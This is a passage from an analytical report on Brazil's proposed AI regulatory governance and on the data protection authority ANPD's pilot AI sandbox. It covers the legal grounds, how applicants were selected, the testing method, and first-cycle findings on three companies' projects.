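Sectoral authorities would run the rest. This division would settle the recruitment case, but it could send the grid system to ANPD because that system is high-risk. That fits poorly with Palma's argument that sectoral regulators know their industries best. The last situation is also broad enough to cover almost any interesting project. A better rule might give ANPD the cases without a clear sectoral regulator and require joint sandboxes for high-risk systems that use personal data.

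Dora Kaufman, who researches AI at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, went further in a presentation to the Chamber. She proposed that the law set broad principles and that the sectoral agencies take the lead. SIA would help them harmonise their rules and share good practice, and its members would elect a coordinator from among themselves for a two-year term. Once they had the necessary training and staff, ministries would regulate sectors that have no agency. The Ministry of Labour would then presumably regulate the recruitment tool.

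Kaufman argued that ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. This may well be true of AI overall, especially in industry, but many of the uses the bill treats as high-risk, such as hiring, university admissions and medical diagnosis, depend on personal data, so ANPD would be involved in them whoever coordinated SIA. A rotating coordinator would also have to rebuild its expertise every two years, and a ministry would be less independent of the government than an agency.

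Her proposal would name the sectoral regulators in the law, a clear advantage because companies would not have to wait for the executive's list. She named thirteen, including Aneel, Anvisa, ANTT and the Central Bank, but not CVM, despite its experience with sandboxes. That omission suggests that Congress would need to check such a list carefully or allow the executive to add to it.

### The executive's own bill

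On 8 December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill to create SIA. According to IAB, the system's new name is the National System for Development, Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which adds "development" but keeps the acronym. *Nota Técnica PL 6237 Governança IA*, a technical note from CGI.br, the committee that guides internet policy in Brazil, identifies the bill as PL 6237 and lists coordinating strategic action among the bill's aims.

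The constitutional reason for a second bill is Article 61, which allows only the president to introduce bills on certain subjects, including the creation of federal bodies. The Supreme Court has often applied the same limit to laws that give existing bodies new duties. Because PL 2338 came from a senator, a court could strike down any part of it that made ANPD the national AI regulator, even if the president had signed the law.

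The Senate seems to have noticed the problem, since Article 45 only "authorises" the executive to establish SIA. But the following articles give ANPD specific duties, and Article 55 requires federal regulators to open sandboxes. A regulator or company could challenge these provisions on the same ground. The executive's bill would remove much of this risk if Congress passed it and it covered the same duties.

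In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to take up the two bills together. The delay to PL 2338 since then has probably also delayed the executive's bill, because that bill would create a system to enforce a law that does not yet exist.

### ANPD's staff and money

ANPD began work in 2020 as part of the president's office and became a separate body in 2022. In September 2025 the government turned it into a regulatory agency through a provisional measure, a presidential act that becomes law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress later approved the change. According to Palma, the measure was meant to prepare ANPD to coordinate SIA.

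The same measure created 200 specialist posts. ANPD can fill them only through competitive examinations, and only if the budget allows. The new staff will also have work outside AI, because ANPD enforces the LGPD and the 2025 law that protects children online.

Palma doubts that ANPD could handle the role of residual regulator, which might cover every activity in Brazil that has no regulator, including activities that do not exist yet. She warns that such activities could be regulated on paper but not in practice. She suggests, among other remedies, helping other bodies become regulators and giving industry associations some responsibility for regulating themselves. The second would suit sandboxes less well, because an association that depends on its members' fees may be reluctant to stop a member's test.

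Article 74 requires the executive to give ANPD the necessary resources within two years. However, ANPD's duties as coordinator begin at once, while Article 74 takes effect only after the two-year wait. If the deadline is counted from then, the executive could take almost four years to provide the resources.

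## What has ANPD's pilot sandbox done and found?

ANPD chose three companies for its pilot sandbox in 2025 and began the first of six test cycles with them in March 2026. It waived no rules for them. The first cycle was preparation, so its lessons are about running a sandbox. It did not show whether the companies' AI systems are safe or comply with the LGPD.

### The study and the consultation

The pilot goes back to May 2023, when ANPD formed a partnership with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. ANPD's technology and research unit then wrote a study of how a data protection authority could use sandboxes to help regulate new technologies. In early October, ANPD asked for public contributions in *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (2023). It later extended the deadline from 1 November to 1 December to hear from more organisations.

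The main subject was algorithmic transparency, meaning how much people can find out about how an automated system reached a decision about them. Article 20 of the LGPD gives people the right to a review of automated decisions and to an explanation of the criteria behind them. In the consultation, ANPD pointed out that the right to an explanation has limits: it does not cover decisions in which a human takes part, the person has to ask first, and the company can protect its trade secrets. ANPD wanted to see how transparency works in practice before writing rules on it.

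ANPD's consultation on the sandbox received 71 contributions, according to Legismap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*. A legal opinion on the pilot from the Attorney General's Office, AGU (2024), reports that 64 of the 69 respondents who answered a question about who should take part wanted the sandbox open to both public bodies and private companies. It also records 63 answers to the question on algorithmic transparency. Several respondents worried about trade secrets, and some wanted a clearer definition of a decision based "solely" on automated processing.

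*Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*, a joint response to ANPD's consultation from ITS Rio and an economic regulation laboratory at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), discusses the limits of ANPD's powers under Article 55-J of the LGPD. ANPD's staff later concluded that, to stay within those limits, the pilot must include only projects that process personal data.

### Guidance instead of a waiver

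AGU's lawyers found two legal grounds for the pilot. They read the startup law as a general authorisation for public bodies to run sandboxes, so they did not consider the word "sectoral" an obstacle. They also relied on ANPD's duty to analyse the likely effects of a new rule before issuing it. ANPD was already planning rules on AI and personal data, and the pilot could provide evidence for that analysis. Since the pilot would not suspend any rules, the lawyers accepted that ANPD could run it under a public call without first issuing a sandbox regulation.

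AGU objected to one clause in the draft call, in which ANPD promised not to fine participants for breaching the LGPD if they obeyed the call and followed the agency's guidance in good faith. AGU argued that ANPD could decide on a penalty only after looking at the facts of a case, and that a blanket promise weakened participants' duty to comply. It recommended deleting the clause or replacing it with a statement that participants could face penalties.

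ANPD did nearly the opposite. In *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD* (2024), Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director who reported on the draft, proposed wording that rules out penalty proceedings, not only fines, for participants who comply with the call and follow ANPD's guidance promptly and in good faith. She argued that the federal government's own sandbox handbook, published by AGU, favours guidance over punishment. Her colleagues on the board supported her version in January 2025.

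Participants must still comply fully with the LGPD. If a company in the sandbox kept patients' names in its logs for longer than it needed them, ANPD would tell it to delete the names, and would open proceedings only if the company ignored the instruction or acted in bad faith. This approach is close to the European protection against fines, which the Senate text lacks. But it binds only ANPD, so a patient could still sue and Anvisa could still enforce its own rules.

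Another of Wimmer's changes makes the protection more important. An earlier draft barred ANPD's enforcement staff from the commission that runs the sandbox. Her version removed that restriction and listed the enforcement unit among those that should preferably be represented. Enforcement staff would bring knowledge of how violations happen, but participants may be less open with them.

The approved version also excludes tests on the open market or with the general public, so the pilot is closer to a supervised laboratory test with legal advice than to the Central Bank's sandbox, where companies serve real customers. After a suggestion in the consultation, ANPD added a rule that participation does not certify that a company complies with the law.

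### Seventeen applicants for three places

ANPD published Public Call 2/2025 on 27 June 2025. The call offered up to three places in a 20-month programme, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority launched regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. The programme would end in February 2027 if the 20 months are counted from the call's publication. Applications closed on 10 August, according to ABES (2025), a Brazilian software industry association.

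Under the version the board approved, the commission judged projects on criteria that included innovation, techniques for making algorithms more transparent, and benefit to society. Projects gained extra points if they used generative AI or came from a public body or a startup. Applicants had to be legal entities and declare that they had the technical and financial means for the project, because ANPD offered no funding. AGU had warned that a declaration does not prove that a company has the means and had also asked for objective evidence, but Wimmer preferred to limit the paperwork.

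ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/2025* (2025) lists 17 applicants. Seven were ineligible, and four more failed at least one of the selection criteria. The other six passed:

| Rank | Applicant | Score | Place in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metatext | 17.24 | Yes |
| 2 | Synapse | 16.33 | Yes |
| 3 | IA Greenworld | 14.10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prevvine | 14.00 | No |
| 5 | Optimize TI | 10.00 | No |
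| 6 | SIAO | 9.15 | No |

IA Greenworld still held the third place when ANPD published the final results on 14 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. By the time testing began, Prevvine had replaced it. ANPD names Prevvine as a participant in its later documents without explaining the change. Prevvine was next in the ranking, so IA Greenworld probably withdrew or failed to meet a later requirement. Their scores were only 0.10 points apart, so the change probably had little effect on the quality of the group, but it did affect the subject matter because Prevvine brought in a medical product.

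No public body won a place. The Ministry of Integration and Regional Development applied, but ANPD found it ineligible under Article 14 of the call, which in the approved version lists the documents applicants must submit. ANPD's staff had described an early draft as reserving at least one place for a public body. The approved version replaced the reserved place with extra points, which do not help an incomplete application.

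### How the tests work

The University of São Paulo's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM) designed and runs the tests. ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* sets out the method, which the sandbox commission approved.

Before the tests, each company wrote a sandbox plan with CIAAM's help, covering the system, its data and risks, the timetable, the measures of success and any trade secrets. The plan binds the company once the commission approves it. It also includes a discontinuity plan, which the Senate text no longer requires. The discontinuity plan must give a timetable for closing the project and explain how the company will handle the remaining personal data, protect people's rights and check that the closure went as planned. The company must inform the people whose data it used within 30 days of the sandbox's end.

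The first of the six cycles is for preparation. Each of the other five has three phases:

- **Phase A, before the test:** The company describes its system, data flows, security and limits. It rates the maturity of the main components on a nine-level scale, using a guide from Aneel. It also identifies other regulators whose rules may apply, and explains how it will make the system understandable to auditors and to the people it affects.
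- **Phase B, the test:** CIAAM runs tests suited to the product. These can include simulated cases, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and reviews by experts. It also applies UNESCO's ethical framework for AI to all three projects, and ranks the risks by probability and impact.
- **Phase C, after the test:** ANPD and the company record what they learned, update the discontinuity plan and agree on changes for the next cycle. The company may leave some questions unanswered.

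CIAAM checks a company's claims about itself, such as that it deletes chat records after 30 days, against documents and technical logs. If the evidence is insufficient, CIAAM records the measure as unproven and follows it up in the next cycle.

ANPD groups its indicators under six headings: how the system works, data and security, technical maturity, realism and benefits, risks, and governance and regulatory learning. The indicators include the share of safety measures the company has completed and the number of gaps the test reveals in existing rules. ANPD tracks each indicator from a starting value through the cycles. It also distinguishes between completed forms, improvements to the product, and effects on regulation. This is sensible, because the project has so many forms that completing them could easily be mistaken for progress. The method sets no common pass mark, so the results will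 not rank the three products.

In tests that use HarpIA, an evaluation tool from the University of São Paulo, the company must not change its model, prompts or data connections during a round. Otherwise, two doctors who asked the same question could be judging different systems. A company that relies on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so it is asked on the Phase A form whether the model updates automatically and whether the supplier gives notice.

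A weakness of the arrangement is that CIAAM helps the companies write their plans, runs the tests and then judges the results. ANPD reviews CIAAM's work, but the findings would be more convincing if an outside team repeated at least one test.

### The three projects in the first cycle

The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, when CIAAM sent forms to Prevvine and Synapse. ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* describes the work up to late April. ANPD presents its observations on the companies as points to follow up, not as conclusions about whether they comply with the law.

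**Metatext** makes Guardion.AI, a security tool that controls generative AI and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Metatext and ANPD had to narrow the tests before the company could take part, which changed its timetable. The tests now focus on the tool's transparency and on whether bank customers' data stays anonymous after banks pass it to Metatext.

This is harder to ensure for free text than for a table. A bank can delete the column of customers' names, but a customer may still write "I am the only dentist in this town" in a complaint. If someone can identify the customer from the text with reasonable effort, the LGPD still applies. CIAAM and Metatext discussed using synthetic data in later cycles. Synthetic data imitates real records without describing real people. At the end of the first cycle, CIAAM had not chosen a test method and needed more information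 about the model and the anonymisation process.

**Synapse** is developing Trajetto, which uses real-time data to manage passenger flow on railways. *Inovação com propósito* (Steiw, 2025) describes it as a joint project with Insper, a private university in São Paulo. Synapse pseudonymises the data, which usually means replacing identifying details with codes. The LGPD still applies because anyone with the key can reverse the process. CIAAM set aside a computer that only project members can use, worked with Synapse on an encrypted connection, and agreed on fixed times for transferring data. ANPD wants more evidence in later cycles on data flows, risk documentation and the information Synapse gives users.

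**Prevvine** makes STAIDOC, a medical assistant that uses language models adapted to Brazil. CIAAM connected it to HarpIA after three rounds of adjustments, which met the first cycle's goal for this project. In the next phase, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil would each give the assistant 30 prompts and assess its answers. ANPD plans to look at whether users can trace an answer's source, whether the language suits different readers, and how someone can review a wrong answer. It also noted that other regulators' rules might apply.

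The plan gives 150 prompts in all, enough to find common faults, such as answers too technical for patients, but too few to rule out rare and dangerous ones. Even if all 150 answers were safe, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 2%, assuming the prompts were typical of real use. According to the meeting schedule, Prevvine was also to draft the questionnaire that the professionals would use to judge its product. CIAAM should check it carefully, since a company may leave out questions on which it expects to do badly.

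### Problems with communication

Most of the concrete lessons from the first cycle are administrative. The companies were emailing documents to the CIAAM coordinator's university address. ANPD wanted these files to stay on a shared platform, so the teams set up a Microsoft Teams group for documents and messages. This measure is basic but important, because the companies share source code and details of their security. Emailed questions received an answer within two days.

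The legal and technical teams also had to learn to work together. They decided the legal team would attend all the technical team's meetings, because technical problems can raise legal questions. For example, a lawyer who hears that a model stores conversations can ask at once how long it keeps them and who can read them.

ANPD also proposed a protocol for using synthetic data in the sandbox. If synthetic records are too clean, a system will pass a test that it would fail with real ones. Any AI sandbox that avoids real personal data will face this problem, so the protocol may be the first cycle's most useful product for other regulators.

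Preparation took almost three years, from the agreement with CAF to the first cycle, and five weeks of that cycle then passed without a full test. A second sandbox should be faster because ANPD can reuse its call, forms and test method. But a regulator that started from nothing on the day the AI bill became law could easily need the full two years before the sandbox articles apply.

### What three companies can show

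ANPD can use the pilot to learn whether its procedures work, and even a single case can reveal a faulty rule. For example, if Metatext cannot tell when a bank's free text counts as anonymous, other companies probably have the same difficulty, and ANPD could publish guidance for all of them.

The pilot is much weaker evidence of how well sandboxes improve AI products. ANPD will compare each system with its own earlier versions, but companies also improve their products outside sandboxes. Without similar companies for comparison, ANPD cannot tell how much of the change came from its supervision. It also chose participants partly for their efforts to be transparent, so it will learn little about companies that prefer not to explain their systems.

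The projects don't fit the pilot's main subject especially well. According to AGU, ANPD's aims included promoting algorithmic transparency and working out how humans should intervene in automated decisions. The clearest cases under Article 20 are systems that reject a loan or job application without a human decision. Metatext's tool protects other AI systems, Synapse's manages crowds, and Prevvine's gives medical information that a professional may or may not use. ANPD can learn something about explaining AI from all three, but none is an obvious test of a person's right to have an automated decision reviewed.

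The pilot's largest gap as a guide to the AI bill's national scheme is that ANPD is not testing a waiver of any rules. The pilot therefore cannot show which rules hold back useful products, or whether people remain safe when a regulator relaxes one. It also includes no public bodies and no tests on the open market. Other regulators' rules come up in the forms, but describing an overlap with Anvisa is much easier than agreeing with it on how to run a test.

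*Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an article by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, presents the sandbox as ANPD's response to the lack of an AI law. The sandbox has three places, so it can be only a small part of that response, and expanding it would take many more people. ANPD credits 11 of its own staff and 23 outside contributors in its description of the method, including CIAAM's researchers and five health professionals. Many of them presumably work on the pilot part-time, but that is still 34 people for three companies. A sectoral regulator without a university partner would probably have to run simpler tests or admit fewer participants.
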